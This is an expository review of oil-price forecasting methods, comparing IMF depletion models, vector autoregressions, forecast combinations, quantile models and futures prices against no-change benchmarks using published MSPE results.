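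Few people predicted the fall in oil prices, even after the shale boom had started. Before the fall, *The US Tight Oil Revolution in a Global Perspective*, from the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, argued that three years of rapid growth in American production had not caused a sharp drop in prices, and doubted that further growth would. By FRED's quarterly figures, the price then fell from $106 in the second quarter of 2014 to $33 in the first quarter of 2016. Some of the IMF team, including Kumhof and Benes, also considered shale in *The Future of Oil*, a conference summary that followed up their 2012 paper and shares its main title. It concluded that shale would "not halt but only postpone" the rise in prices.

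The failure also casts doubt on the model's account of the past. Benes and colleagues attributed the early part of the price rise after 2002 mainly to strong demand, but they found that insufficient supply was the main factor by 2008 and accounted for nearly all of the gap between the price and its expected path by 2011. The expected path itself rose steeply because of depletion. But a flat stretch of output looks the same in the data whether oil is running out or companies need several years to respond to high prices. The growth in output after 2011 favours the second explanation.

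### The 2017 model

With shale now in plain view, a later IMF team revised the model. Arezki, Jakab and colleagues (2017), in *Oil Prices and the Global Economy*, kept the demand equation almost unchanged and rewrote the supply equation:

annual output ÷ cumulative output = a − bₜ × cumulative output + c × (this year's price)^θ + d × average of (price)^θ four to six years ago

The main change is that b now varies over time, as bₜ. A breakthrough in extraction or the discovery of new fields lowers bₜ, and output stays higher for years afterwards. The d term still represents exploration in response to high prices. The estimate of θ is about 0.12, so each successive price increase brings less additional oil. The model includes efficiency of use on the demand side. When oil is expensive, people replace their cars with more economical ones over about ten years. The user can also add efficiency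 gains unrelated to price.

Arezki and colleagues estimated the model on annual data for 1983 to 2014, again with tight priors for demand and very loose ones for supply. They compared its price forecast errors with those of a random walk, and its output forecast errors with those of the EIA.

| Years ahead | Price: model | Price: random walk | MSPE ratio for price | Output: model | Output: EIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
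| 1 | 20.76 | 24.99 | 0.69 | 1.37 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 27.32 | 42.53 | 0.41 | 1.88 | 2.78 |
| 3 | 31.42 | 54.25 | 0.34 | 2.51 | 3.97 |
| 4 | 32.56 | 68.85 | 0.22 | 2.69 | 4.99 |
| 5 | 32.12 | 82.55 | 0.15 | 2.98 | 5.97 |

The model was more accurate at every horizon, though its lead over the random walk was smaller than in 2012, especially one year ahead. Arezki and colleagues don't state which years the test covers or whether they re-estimated the model for each forecast, so the test may not be truly out-of-sample. The sample ends in 2014, so it leaves out the low prices of 2015 and 2016. The random walk's large errors at long horizons suggest that the price rise of the 2000s still dominates the comparison.

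They did not offer a single forecast for the following decade. Their central scenario, which they called illustrative, assumed world growth of 3.8% a year and had the price reaching about $90 by 2025, in 2013 dollars. They then changed one assumption at a time:

- With world growth of 3.5%, the price reached about $80, and with 4% about $100.
- If oil use per unit of GDP fell by one percentage point more over the ten years than in the central scenario, the price was again about $80. If it fell by one point less, the price was about $100.
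- A gradual loss of 1 million barrels a day of supply by 2025 raised the price to about $110.

Brent averaged $69 in 2025, according to FRED's *Crude Oil Prices*. That is $50 in 2013 dollars. The EIA described the 2025 average as the lowest since 2020, even after adjusting for inflation. A forecaster who assumed in 2016 that the real price would not change would have predicted $42.

These were conditional forecasts, so part of the gap may come from the assumptions about growth and efficiency. But none of the changes listed above brought the price close to $50. Arezki and colleagues also warned that prices might overshoot, because companies would invest less if oil stayed cheap for two more years, and the later rise would be steeper. They added that this scenario might be too dramatic, because shale producers could restart faster than the model's average supplier. The real price climbed to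 $77 in 2022, in 2013 dollars, but was falling again the next year.

Because bₜ can vary, the model can fit the shale boom after it has happened. But forecasting the 2025 price in 2017 required values of bₜ for the next eight years, and past output contains no information about a drilling method that companies have yet to develop. The tests could not detect this weakness. Both models had their biggest lead over the random walk at five years because a correct trend helps more the longer it continues, but when the trend breaks, the errors also grow over time.

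## Small vector autoregressions against the no-change forecast

After about 2009, research on forecasting the oil price over the next few months turned from large systems of equations to vector autoregressions (VARs), small models in which each variable depends on past values of all the variables. Baumeister (2014) attributes the renewed interest in forecasting methods to the volatility of the real oil price since 2003.

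### Four variables and twelve months of history

The best-known version has four variables, measured monthly:

- the percentage change in world crude oil output
- an index of world economic activity
- the logarithm of the real oil price
- the change in world crude oil stocks

If y stands for the list of all four, the model is:

yₜ = c + B₁yₜ₋₁ + B₂yₜ₋₂ + … + B₁₂yₜ₋₁₂ + uₜ

Each B is a four-by-four table of coefficients, and uₜ holds the month's surprises, the part of each variable that couldn't be predicted from past values. The price equation has 49 coefficients, one for each variable in each of the past twelve months plus a constant, and the four equations together have 196.

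The activity index comes from the cost of shipping dry bulk cargo. Freight rates rise when world demand for industrial raw materials rises, and the rates are available immediately and never revised. The stocks variable is rougher. No monthly figures exist for world crude stocks, so economists multiply American crude stocks by the ratio of OECD to American petroleum stocks. Like the Dées price rule, this estimate misses oil that China puts into storage.

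To forecast three months ahead, the forecaster calculates next month's values for all four variables, treats them as if they had happened, and repeats the calculation twice. The model therefore produces its own forecasts of output, activity and stocks, and nobody has to guess OPEC's quotas. This is a great practical advantage over the Dées model. The drawback is that OPEC appears only as part of world output.

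### Telling supply, demand and storage apart

If the price comes out 5% higher than the VAR predicted, a pipeline may have failed, Asian factories may have ordered more fuel, or traders may have filled their tanks because they feared a war. The surprises in uₜ are mixtures of these shocks, and the economist needs assumptions beyond the data to separate them.

Kilian's 2009 model, which had no variable for oil stocks, assumed that oil producers don't respond to demand within the same month, and that world activity doesn't respond within the same month to events specific to the oil market. Under these assumptions, any surprise in output is a supply shock. The part of the price surprise that supply and world activity don't explain is a shock to demand for oil in particular, such as one caused by fear of a future shortage.

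Kilian and Murphy added stocks and used the direction of each variable's response instead:

| Shock | Oil output | World activity | Real price | Stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply disruption | Falls | Falls | Rises | Either |
| Stronger world demand | Rises | Rises | Rises | Either |
| More demand for storage | Rises | Falls | Rises | Rise |

Many sets of coefficients satisfy these signs, so the two economists also limited how strongly oil supply and demand can respond to the price within a month. The limit on supply matters a great deal because, if producers can hardly respond in a month, a price jump with almost no change in output must have started on the demand side.

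Baumeister and Kilian used this model to explain past prices. They attributed the 1979 surge to a booming world economy and, from May, to demand for storage. The loss of Iranian output contributed little. They found that most of the rise between 2003 and mid-2008 came from unexpectedly strong world demand, and that demand for storage was not decisive. This finding contradicts Kaufmann, who thought speculation had magnified the 2008 spike.

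Their finding of no speculation is more convincing because the same model does detect speculation in 1979, 1986 and 1990–91. But it only detects speculation that involves storing oil above ground. If producers leave oil in the ground because they expect higher prices, the model classifies that as a supply shock.

A forecaster can ignore this dispute, because the best guess of every future shock is zero however one labels the past ones. The forecast therefore depends only on the B coefficients. Economists call the model without labelled shocks the *reduced form*. The labels are necessary for estimating what a particular event would do to the price.

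### Scenarios from a VAR

For a scenario, the economist adds a chosen sequence of shocks to the model and records how far the price moves from the ordinary forecast. Baumeister and Kilian calculated several in 2011:

| Scenario | Shock added | Effect on the real price |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq returns to its output before August 1990 | World output rises 1.1% | About −5% |
| Libya stops producing | World output falls 2.2% | Up to +7% |
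| Fear of war, as in 1990–91 | The storage shocks of March 1990 to March 1991 | +19%, then −11% after 15 months |
| Fear of war, as in 1979 | The storage shocks of January 1979 to February 1980 | Up to +22% |
| World demand surges | The demand shocks of September 2007 to June 2008 | Up to +50% |

The Libyan estimate is much smaller than the 22% that Smith's elasticities would give. It implies a combined elasticity of about 0.3.

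Adding fear on the scale of 1990 to the Libyan loss raised the estimated price increase to 23%, which would have taken the price from $88 in January 2011 to about $108 by July. WTI had already reached $114 by the end of April. Baumeister and Kilian took this as a sign of even stronger demand for storage. It could equally mean that the model underestimates the effect of losing Libyan oil, and this comparison can't show which explanation is right.

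The effects in these VARs are also constant over time, a limitation that matters more for scenarios than for forecasts. Losing 2.2% of world output raises the modelled price by 7% whether OPEC has five million barrels a day of spare capacity or none. The Dées model at least includes capacity utilisation.

The four-variable model also does not distinguish a barrel lost in Iran from one lost in Saudi Arabia. *Country-Specific Oil Supply Shocks and the Global Economy* (Mohaddes and Pesaran, 2016) makes that distinction with a quarterly global VAR, estimated for 27 countries or regions on data from 1979 to 2013. Each country or region has its own small model, in which averages of other countries' variables represent the rest of the world, and a model of the oil market links them. Saudi Arabia makes up most of any output lost in Iran, and the effect on the world economy is small. No other producer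 fills the gap when Saudi output falls, so the oil price rises permanently and GDP falls in both advanced and emerging economies.

The global VAR is closer in size to the old equation systems and is designed for counterfactual analysis. Analysts can use it to study questions about Saudi Arabia that they can't study with the four-variable model, but they have to assume that Saudi Arabia would still behave as it did, on average, between 1979 and 2013.

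### The real-time contests

In their first comparison, Baumeister and Kilian forecast the real price of oil up to twelve months ahead, over a test period from January 1992 to June 2010. Their real-time data had gaps because the price that US refiners pay for imported crude is published two or three months late, and data on OECD stocks six months late. They extended the refiners' price using the growth rate of WTI, which is known immediately, and filled in world output using simple averages of past growth.

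The table shows MSPE ratios against the no-change forecast based on the previous month's average.

| Months ahead | Refiners' price: VAR, 12 lags | Refiners' price: Bayesian VAR, 24 lags | Refiners' price: own past only | WTI: Bayesian VAR, 24 lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 9 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
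| 12 | 0.97 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The gains for the refiners' price are large at one and three months but disappear by six months. At longer horizons, a model that uses only the price's own past does better than either VAR. The Bayesian VAR was the best at predicting direction, getting it right 61% of the time one month ahead and 65% three months ahead.

A VAR with 24 monthly lags has 97 coefficients in each equation, and only about 200 months of data were available to estimate them at the start of the test. For WTI one month ahead, the MSPE ratio was 1.12 with ordinary estimation and 0.86 with Bayesian estimation. Baumeister and Kilian set the tightness of the prior from the data available at each date, so they could not choose it after seeing the results.

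No existing test could establish whether these real-time reductions in MSPE were statistically significant. Tests were possible with fully revised data, and the short-horizon reductions in that data were highly significant.

However, most of the gain came between 2008 and 2010. Both the Bayesian VAR and the no-change forecast were too low in early 2008 and too high later that year, but the VAR got the direction right, so its errors were smaller. In the sixteen years before 2008, the difference between the two was much smaller.

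Having the final refiners' price on time would have improved the Bayesian VAR's one-month ratio from 0.81 to 0.76. Statisticians revise the figures for world oil output nearly nine times on average, but better output figures would have made no difference.

### Combining six kinds of forecast

Some methods forecast best over three months and others over two years, so it is natural to average their forecasts. If one forecast is $6 too high and another is $4 too low, their average is only $1 too high. Averaging can't help when every model misses in the same direction.

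Baumeister and Kilian (2013), in *Forecasting the Real Price of Oil in a Changing World*, combined six forecasts:

- the four-variable VAR
- a forecast that raises or lowers the oil price in line with recent changes in the prices of other industrial raw materials
- a forecast from oil futures
- the no-change forecast
- a forecast from the gap between gasoline and crude prices
- a forecast from the gasoline and heating oil gaps together, with coefficients that drift over time

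The last two rest on the idea that refiners will pay more for crude when its products sell well. Measures of world demand improve forecasts most over the first three months, and product prices do so from one to two years ahead.

They tested the combination from January 1992 to September 2012, at horizons of 1 to 24 months. Dropping the no-change and gasoline forecasts improved the results up to 18 months ahead. The remaining four had these results for the refiners' price:

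| Months ahead | MSPE ratio: all six | MSPE ratio: best four | Correct direction: best four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 55% |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 61% |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 56% |
| 12 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 61% |
| 18 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 60% |
| 24 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 56% |

For quarterly average prices, the same four reduced the MSPE by up to 12% and predicted the direction correctly up to 72% of the time. From 2001 onwards, the six-model combination had consistently beaten the no-change forecast when predicting 18 months ahead or less, so its success didn't depend on 2008 alone. But one month ahead, its ratio of 0.92 is much worse than the 0.75 that the VAR achieved alone in the earlier comparison. Combining models loses some accuracy at each horizon but limits the damage if one model fails.

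Such results are delicate, as the choice of weights shows. In the July 2013 version of the same paper, weights based on each model's accuracy over the past twelve months worked best. They cut the MSPE by up to 18%, and the combination beat the no-change forecast at every horizon up to two years. In the November version, equal weights worked best, the largest monthly gain was 13%, and the advantage ended at 18 months.

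The November version also explains why recent accuracy is a poor guide. The error of a twelve-month forecast can be measured only after the twelve months have passed and reliable data have appeared, which takes about six months more. The weights therefore reflect which model was good a year and a half earlier. Performance weights would have made the forecasts considerably more accurate if the final data had been available immediately.

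In *Are There Gains from Pooling Real-Time Oil Price Forecasts?*, Baumeister, Kilian and Lee later allowed a different combination of forecasts at each horizon and reported an MSPE 3% to 29% below that of the no-change forecast. A single well-chosen model for each horizon was sometimes more accurate, but its performance was much less stable over time.

Luo, Kang and Luo (2025), in *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering*, combined forecasts using weights that change over time and favour models whose forecasts differ from the others', because a model that duplicates another adds little. On monthly Brent prices, this method was more accurate at every horizon than equal weights, a standard Bayesian average and an otherwise similar scheme without the reward for difference. These comparisons are evidence about how to combine models, but they don't show whether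 the combined forecast beats the no-change forecast.

### Gains that come and go

Baumeister and Kilian had already noticed that their VAR worked best when world demand kept moving in one direction, as it did for much of 2002 to 2011. At other times it was only about as accurate as the no-change forecast. In 2013 they saw signs that one of these less favorable periods had begun in 2011, and they expected it to last as long as the world economy stagnated.

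In December 2010, for example, their VAR predicted that after the initial rise from $97 to $105, the real price would fall to between $75 and $83 in the second year. Instead, by the IMF average used for the depletion models, oil cost $104 in 2011 and still $96 in 2014, so the no-change forecast was much closer.

Researchers at central banks and the IMF found the same unevenness in other data. Manescu and Van Robays (2014), in *Forecasting the Brent Oil Price*, found considerable instability in every model they tested and warned that average scores can hide it. Their remedy was also to combine forecasts, in this case from futures, risk-adjusted futures, a Bayesian VAR and a theoretical model of the oil market. On average, the combination beat both futures and the no-change forecast up to eleven quarters ahead.

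In *Forecasting the Nominal Brent Oil Price with VARs*, Beckers and Beidas-Strom (2015) found that most of their VARs were more accurate than futures or the no-change forecast for up to two years. Futures and no-change forecasts were too low on average, as one would expect after a long price rise. But small changes in the VARs' variables, sample or number of lags sometimes gave widely different forecasts, so picking one VAR from many good ones is riskier than its average accuracy suggests.

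However, the combined forecasts kept their average advantage in a longer test. Garratt and colleagues extended the data to the end of 2017, past the price collapse that began in 2014, and added Brent. They built 319 monthly vintages of the data, each containing only the figures that forecasters had on that date. The combined forecasts worked about as well for Brent as for the other prices, whose results were similar to the original ones. Because these results are averages over 25 years, the forecasts could still have missed the collapse itself.

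### How averaging makes the price look predictable

Nearly all these comparisons use a no-change forecast based on an average price, which gives the models an advantage even if nobody can predict the price.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a month has two trading days and that the price moves up or down by $1 each day, at random. It was $80 on the first day and $81 on the second, so the month's average is $80.50. Four outcomes are equally likely next month:

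| Prices next month | Average | Squared error of $80.50 | Squared error of $81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $82, $83 | $82.50 | 4 | 2.25 |
| $82, $81 | $81.50 | 1 | 0.25 |
| $80, $81 | $80.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| $80, $79 | $79.50 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Mean | | 1.50 | 1.25 |

Using the latest price as the forecast gives an MSPE ratio of 0.83 relative to using the average, even though the daily price is completely random. Measured from $80.50, the price also seems more likely to rise than to fall.

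With 21 trading days, the same arithmetic gives a ratio of 0.54. Benmoussa, Ellwanger and Snudden (2020), in *The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil*, report a gain of up to 45% from using the last daily price, almost exactly the 46% that this ratio implies. Always predicting that next month's average will move from this month's average towards the latest price would give the right direction about 74% of the time.

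A model can capture part of this effect without using daily prices. When the price rises during a month, the next month's average tends to be higher, so changes in monthly averages are correlated from one month to the next. If daily price changes are random, the correlation is about 0.25, enough to lower the one-month MSPE by about 7%. In the first Baumeister and Kilian comparison, a model that used only WTI's own past lowered the one-month MSPE by 8%. Nearly all of that gain could come from averaging.

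The effect shrinks quickly at longer horizons. The next table compares the four-model combination's results for WTI with the ratio the latest daily price would achieve if the price followed a pure random walk.

| Months ahead | Four-model combination | Latest daily price (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 12 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 18 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
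| 24 | 1.02 | 0.99 |

In this rough comparison, the combination does much worse at one month, about the same at three and six months, and clearly better only at about a year. The right-hand column is only a guide because real oil prices aren't a perfect random walk.

Tests on actual data show similar results. Ellwanger and Snudden, whose one-month result is the strongest evidence against the VARs, also found that the end-of-month price was a significantly more accurate forecast than the monthly average for up to a year. Benmoussa and colleagues estimated the models on month-end prices to give them the same advantage. This improved the forecasts by as much as 45% at short horizons, far more than any new model or combination had, but only the futures-based forecast was significantly more accurate than the latest price, and only beyond nine months.

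*A Reappraisal of Real-time Forecasts of the Real Price of Oil* (Benyo, Ellwanger and Snudden, 2025) repeated Baumeister and Kilian's comparison with the month-end price as the no-change forecast. The models showed no consistently significant improvement over that forecast at short horizons.

A central bank may still want to forecast the monthly average price, because that is what enters its inflation figures, but it can start from the latest daily price. The economic information in the VAR may well be useful, but over the next month or two it is less useful than the price at the end of the month.

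### Forecasting the range of prices

A forecaster may care more about how bad things could get than about the most likely price. The quantile VAR of Bjørnland and colleagues estimates separate coefficients for different quantiles of the price. The actual price should fall below the 10% quantile one time in ten and exceed the 90% quantile one time in ten. The 50% quantile is the median.

The model has three variables: the real oil price, world consumption of liquid fuels and one further predictor, such as an index of economic uncertainty. It uses four months of history. The data run from January 1975 to February 2025, and the longer of the two main test periods starts in 2008.

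The score for a quantile forecast penalises prices above and below the forecast differently, except at the median. If the 10% quantile is $60 and the price is $50, the penalty is 0.9 × 10, or 9. If the price is $70, the penalty is 0.1 × 10, or 1.

The table shows the model's score divided by that of the no-change forecast for 2008 to 2025, with economic uncertainty as the third variable.

| Months ahead | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
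|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.13 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 12 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.14 |

The median forecast beats the no-change forecast by 7% or 8% for two months, and then the advantage disappears. Even that gain is doubtful, because the comparison uses monthly average prices. If daily price changes are random, starting the no-change forecast from the latest daily price would reduce its average one-month error by about 27%. Bjørnland and colleagues kept the monthly average because there are no daily consumer prices, but this problem seems surmountable, since Benmoussa and colleagues constructed a series of real month-end prices.

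The improvement in the lower tail lasts a full year and is much larger than the gain for the median. In the price collapse of 2014 to 2016, the six-month score was about a third of the no-change forecast's. The reason may be that financial stress and uncertainty often build up before demand for oil collapses. But the choice of uncertainty as the predictor benefits from hindsight. The study considers twelve predictors, and with the index of world activity the twelve-month score was 52% worse than the no-change forecast's. Uncertainty also failed at times. During the pandemic, its twelve-month score was nearly twice as bad as the no-change forecast's.

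Price spikes were harder to forecast. Using world activity or oil stocks as a predictor improved forecasts by up to about 6% at two to four months, but the gains did not last. In 2021 and 2022, as economies reopened and Russia invaded Ukraine, upper-tail forecasts using each of four predictors scored 21% to 38% worse than the no-change forecast at one month, but 14% to 28% better at six months.

Bjørnland and colleagues got better results for the upper tail by combining the quantile VAR with a VAR in which the typical size of shocks changes over time. With an index of financial uncertainty and a 40% weight on the quantile VAR, the combination scored about 3% better on average than the second model alone for the upper tail and 9% better for the lower tail. The second model widens its range of possible prices when the market becomes volatile, so it can adapt after a supply disruption has begun,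 but it has no variable that could be used to predict one.

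## Futures prices as a forecast

In tests by Benmoussa and colleagues, only futures prices were significantly more accurate than the latest spot price as forecasts at long horizons. A futures forecast needs no estimated coefficients, because traders agree every day on prices for delivery one month, one year or several years ahead, and a forecaster can copy them. The quality of these forecasts depends partly on how the market sets the prices.

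### Interest, storage and the convenience yield

A refiner that will need oil in a year can buy it now and store it, or agree today on a price for delivery next year. Storing it costs interest on the purchase price and rent for the tank. It also has a benefit, because a refiner with oil on site can keep running when a cargo is late. Economists call this benefit the convenience yield. Reeve and Vigfusson (2011), in *Evaluating the Forecasting Performance of Commodity Futures Prices*, combine the three in one formula:

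futures price = spot price × (1 + interest rate + storage cost − convenience yield)

The storage cost and the convenience yield are shares of the spot price. If the futures price is higher than the formula implies, a trader can borrow money, buy oil, store it and deliver it at the agreed price for a guaranteed profit. Such trades raise the spot price and lower the futures price until the profit disappears. If the futures price is too low, a company with stored oil can sell it now, earn interest on the money and buy it back through a futures contract. Few companies can do this when stocks are low. The remaining barrels then have a high convenience yield, and the spot price can rise far above the futures price.

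The table shows two invented markets. Interest is 4% a year and storage costs 5% a year in both. The convenience yield is 1% where stocks are ample and 20% where they are scarce.

| Delivery | Ample stocks | Scarce stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Now | $80.00 | $100.00 |
| In 3 months | $81.60 | $97.25 |
| In 6 months | $83.20 | $94.50 |
| In 12 months | $86.40 | $89.00 |

Traders call a rising curve *contango* and a falling one *backwardation*. Oil was in steep contango in December 2008, when the spot price was around $40 and the twelve-month futures price was above $55. Tanks on land were nearly full, so companies were storing oil in tankers, which costs much more. At an interest rate of 1%, the cost of storage minus the convenience yield must have been more than $14 a barrel for the year.

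Oil futures curves have sloped down more often than up. In Reeve and Vigfusson's data, which end in 2010, the twelve-month futures price was more than 5% below the spot price 47% of the time and more than 5% above it 25% of the time.

The formula contains no forecast of the oil price. News that oil will be scarcer next year raises the spot and futures prices together, so a flat curve doesn't mean traders have overlooked growing demand. The agricultural economist Holbrook Working made a similar point in a 1942 article that Alquist and colleagues cite, criticising economists for supposing that futures prices reflect expectations more strongly than spot prices do.

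### The risk premium

A second formula links the futures price to what traders expect:

futures price = expected spot price + risk premium

Oil producers sell futures to protect themselves against a fall in price, and oil users buy them to protect against a rise. If more producers than users want protection, speculators have to buy the remaining contracts. They will want a futures price below the spot price they expect, so that they earn a profit on average for taking the risk. The risk premium is then negative.

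Baumeister and Kilian (2016), in *A General Approach to Recovering Market Expectations from Futures Prices*, give the general formula:

risk premium = covariance of S and Q ÷ expected value of Q

Here S is the future spot price and Q measures how much investors value an extra dollar in each possible future. Suppose oil will cost either $60 in a weak economy or $100 in a strong one, with equal probability, so the expected price is $80. Investors value an extra dollar at 1.2 in the weak economy, where they are poorer, and at 0.8 in the strong one. The covariance is then −4 and the expected value of Q is 1, which gives a futures price of $76. A forecaster who took $76 as the market's expectation would underestimate it by $4. The futures price equals the expected spot price only if the covariance is zero.

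Two things suggest that the premium in oil is small. Reeve and Vigfusson show that producers' and users' positions in energy futures nearly cancel out, which leaves little risk for speculators to take on. Producers and users can also protect themselves by adjusting their stocks, so they won't pay much more for protection through futures than those adjustments would cost.

Economists test for a premium with a regression:

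percentage change in spot price = α + β × percentage gap between futures and spot price

If futures prices are right on average, α is zero and β is one. Reeve and Vigfusson could not reject this for twelve-month oil futures between 1990 and 2010. Federal Reserve economists Haag, Hottman and Tinkham (2026) ran the newest test in *Revisiting the Forecasting Potential of Futures Prices*, using forecasts made since 2005. They rejected the hypothesis for WTI at three, six and twelve months, but for Brent only at twelve. They estimate that when the twelve-month Brent futures price was 10% below the spot price, the spot price then fell by about 13% on average, more than the futures price implied.

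A rejection doesn't prove that a risk premium exists, because futures prices can also be wrong on average when traders' expectations are biased. Chinn and Coibion (2014), in *The Predictive Content of Commodity Futures*, point out that the regression tests two assumptions at once, an efficient market and unbiased expectations.

### Futures against the no-change forecast

Alquist and Kilian's *What Do We Learn from the Price of Crude Oil Futures?* (2010) is the best-known comparison. It used end-of-month WTI prices, so monthly averaging did not handicap its no-change forecast. The table compares its MSPE ratios with those of two later studies that extended the test period.

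| Months ahead | Alquist and Kilian, 1991 to February 2007 | Alquist and colleagues, 1991 to 2009 | Baumeister and Kilian, 1992 to June 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.99 | |
| 3 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 1.16 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 12 | 1.17 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

Only the 0.88 is a statistically significant improvement. At one to six months, futures and the latest price are about equally accurate in the longer samples. At twelve months, futures were clearly less accurate than the latest price in the shorter sample, but clearly more accurate with seven more years of data.

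Much of that change came from a short period. Alquist and colleagues repeated the twelve-month test with daily prices and found a significant gain of 7%. When they excluded the data after March 2008, futures were less accurate than the no-change forecast. The excluded months included the steep contango of December 2008, when futures correctly implied that prices would recover.

Judging by Alquist and Kilian's figures, futures prices did poorly in the early results mainly because they kept predicting too low a price while oil was getting more expensive. Over twelve months, the futures price was $4.01 too low on average, and the no-change forecast was $2.54 too low. A forecast's MSPE is the square of its average error plus the variance of its errors, so the larger average error accounts for about 85% of the difference in MSPE. Alquist and Kilian themselves attributed the poor results to the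 way futures prices swing around the spot price, and thought the average gap between the two mattered less.

Chinn and Coibion studied fourteen commodity futures markets from 1990 to 2012 and found that energy and farm futures predicted prices much better than metals futures did. But oil futures did worse than natural gas and gasoline futures, even though the prices of energy products move closely together. Adding information from other energy futures would have almost doubled the share of oil price changes that a forecaster could explain six and twelve months ahead. They also found that commodity futures in general had become less informative since the early 2000s.

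In *Futures Prices are Useful Predictors of the Spot Price of Crude Oil*, Ellwanger and Snudden (2023) used data up to January 2021 and found that futures were significantly more accurate than the no-change forecast at horizons of one to five years whenever the test period extended beyond 2014. Alquist and colleagues had found futures less accurate at long horizons, with MSPE ratios of 1.16 at two years and 1.28 at five. However, they had only 154 daily prices for the five-year contract and 22 for the seven-year one, and they warned that more data could overturn their results.

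The price collapse probably explains much of the reversal. Oil averaged $104 in 2011 and $43 in 2016, so a no-change forecast for those five years was $61 too high. If the five-year futures price in 2011 had been $90, it would still have been $47 too high, but its squared error would have been 41% smaller. Long-dated futures prices tend to move less than the spot price, so they do better than a no-change forecast when the spot price returns towards its earlier level, as it did after 2014, and worse when it keeps moving away, as it did from 2003 to 2008. One long rise and one collapse provide little evidence about which will happen next.

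Ellwanger and Snudden also report that end-of-month futures prices reduce the one-month mean squared prediction error (MSPE) by 40% relative to a no-change forecast based on the monthly average price. The latest daily spot price alone reduces it by about as much. In *Can Futures Prices Predict the Real Price of Primary Commodities?*, Farag, Snudden and Upton compared futures with a stricter benchmark, the end-of-month no-change forecast, for seventeen commodities, and futures were still more accurate for most of them.

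### When the curve is steep

Futures should be most informative when a disturbance is obviously temporary. If a storm closes a pipeline for a month, the spot price jumps, and a no-change forecast treats that jump as permanent. The futures price for delivery in a year barely moves, because traders expect the pipeline to reopen.

Reeve and Vigfusson therefore grouped their forecasts by the slope of the curve, and Haag and colleagues did the same with newer data. The table compares twelve-month futures with the no-change forecast. Haag and colleagues report ratios of root mean squared errors, so the table shows the squares of those ratios, which are MSPE ratios.

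| Futures price relative to spot price | Reeve and Vigfusson, crude oil, 1990–2010 | Haag and colleagues, WTI, forecasts from 2005 to July 2025 | Haag and colleagues, Brent, same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 15% below | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 5% to 15% below | 1.34 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 5% to 15% above | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| More than 15% above | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Steeply rising curves have a good record in both studies. Falling curves did badly in the older data, partly because traders between 2003 and 2005 kept expecting oil to get cheaper again. In the newer data, steeply falling curves have the best record, but that group must contain few separate episodes because a curve can stay steep for many months. None of these twelve-month forecasts dates from the 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which prompted Haag and colleagues' study.

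Futures were also more accurate than a forecast that part of the past year's price change would reverse. This was true for both WTI and Brent at every slope in the table, even though the rival forecast used hindsight about how much of a change usually reverses. So the futures curve seems to contain information beyond the general tendency of high prices to fall.

Futures forecasts can beat the alternatives and still have large errors. Haag and colleagues found that these errors grow as the curve gets steeper, though more slowly than those of the no-change forecast. Not every study finds that steep curves give futures an added advantage. *Do Commodity Futures Help Forecast Spot Prices?*, a 2011 IMF working paper covering ten commodities at horizons of up to two years, found futures hard to beat, but no more accurate when the curve was steep than when it was flat.

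### Slow learning

According to Reeve and Vigfusson, the forecast errors of 2003 to 2005 arose because traders mistook a permanent shift in the oil price for a temporary one.

Suppose oil has long cost about $30 and rises to $40 because Chinese demand is permanently higher. Traders remember earlier jumps that faded, so they expect half of this one to fade too, and the twelve-month futures price is $35. A year later oil still costs $40. Traders now expect only a quarter of the jump to fade, and the new twelve-month futures price is $37.50. If oil stays at $40 for another year, the first forecast is $5 too low and the second $2.50 too low, while a no-change forecast is right both times. If demand instead keeps growing more than traders expect, the spot price keeps rising and the futures price stays below it for years.

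Nobody can tell from one price jump whether it will last, and these traders' guess would have been reasonable in most earlier cases. A lasting increase in supply, such as shale, would cause the opposite error. Traders who expected a full recovery from the price collapse that began in 2014 would have set futures prices too high.

### Removing the risk premium

Baumeister and Kilian argue instead that from 2003 to mid-2008 traders expected oil to become more expensive, but a risk premium kept futures prices below those expectations.

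To estimate the premium, they calculate the percentage by which the spot price ended up above or below each futures price, and look for variables that predicted this gap. The predictable part of the gap is the premium with its sign reversed. For example, if the futures price is $100 and the regression predicts that the spot price will be 10% lower, the market's expectation is $90 and the risk premium is $10.

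Economists disagree about which variables to use to estimate the premium. Baumeister and Kilian compared seventeen models whose predictors range from interest rates to the positions of silver traders. For May 2008, the models' estimates of the twelve-month premium differed by as much as $61.

Their solution uses the statistical result that no forecast based on the same information has a lower MSPE than the true expected value. The best estimate of the market's expectation should therefore be the one that predicted the spot price most accurately. They reject any adjustment that makes the futures price less accurate. The most accurate predictions came from a model by James Hamilton and Cynthia Wu, which estimates the premium from futures prices alone.

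| Months ahead | Futures price | Futures price minus Hamilton–Wu premium | Same, estimated only with earlier data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 1.21 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 1.37 |
| 12 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 1.51 |

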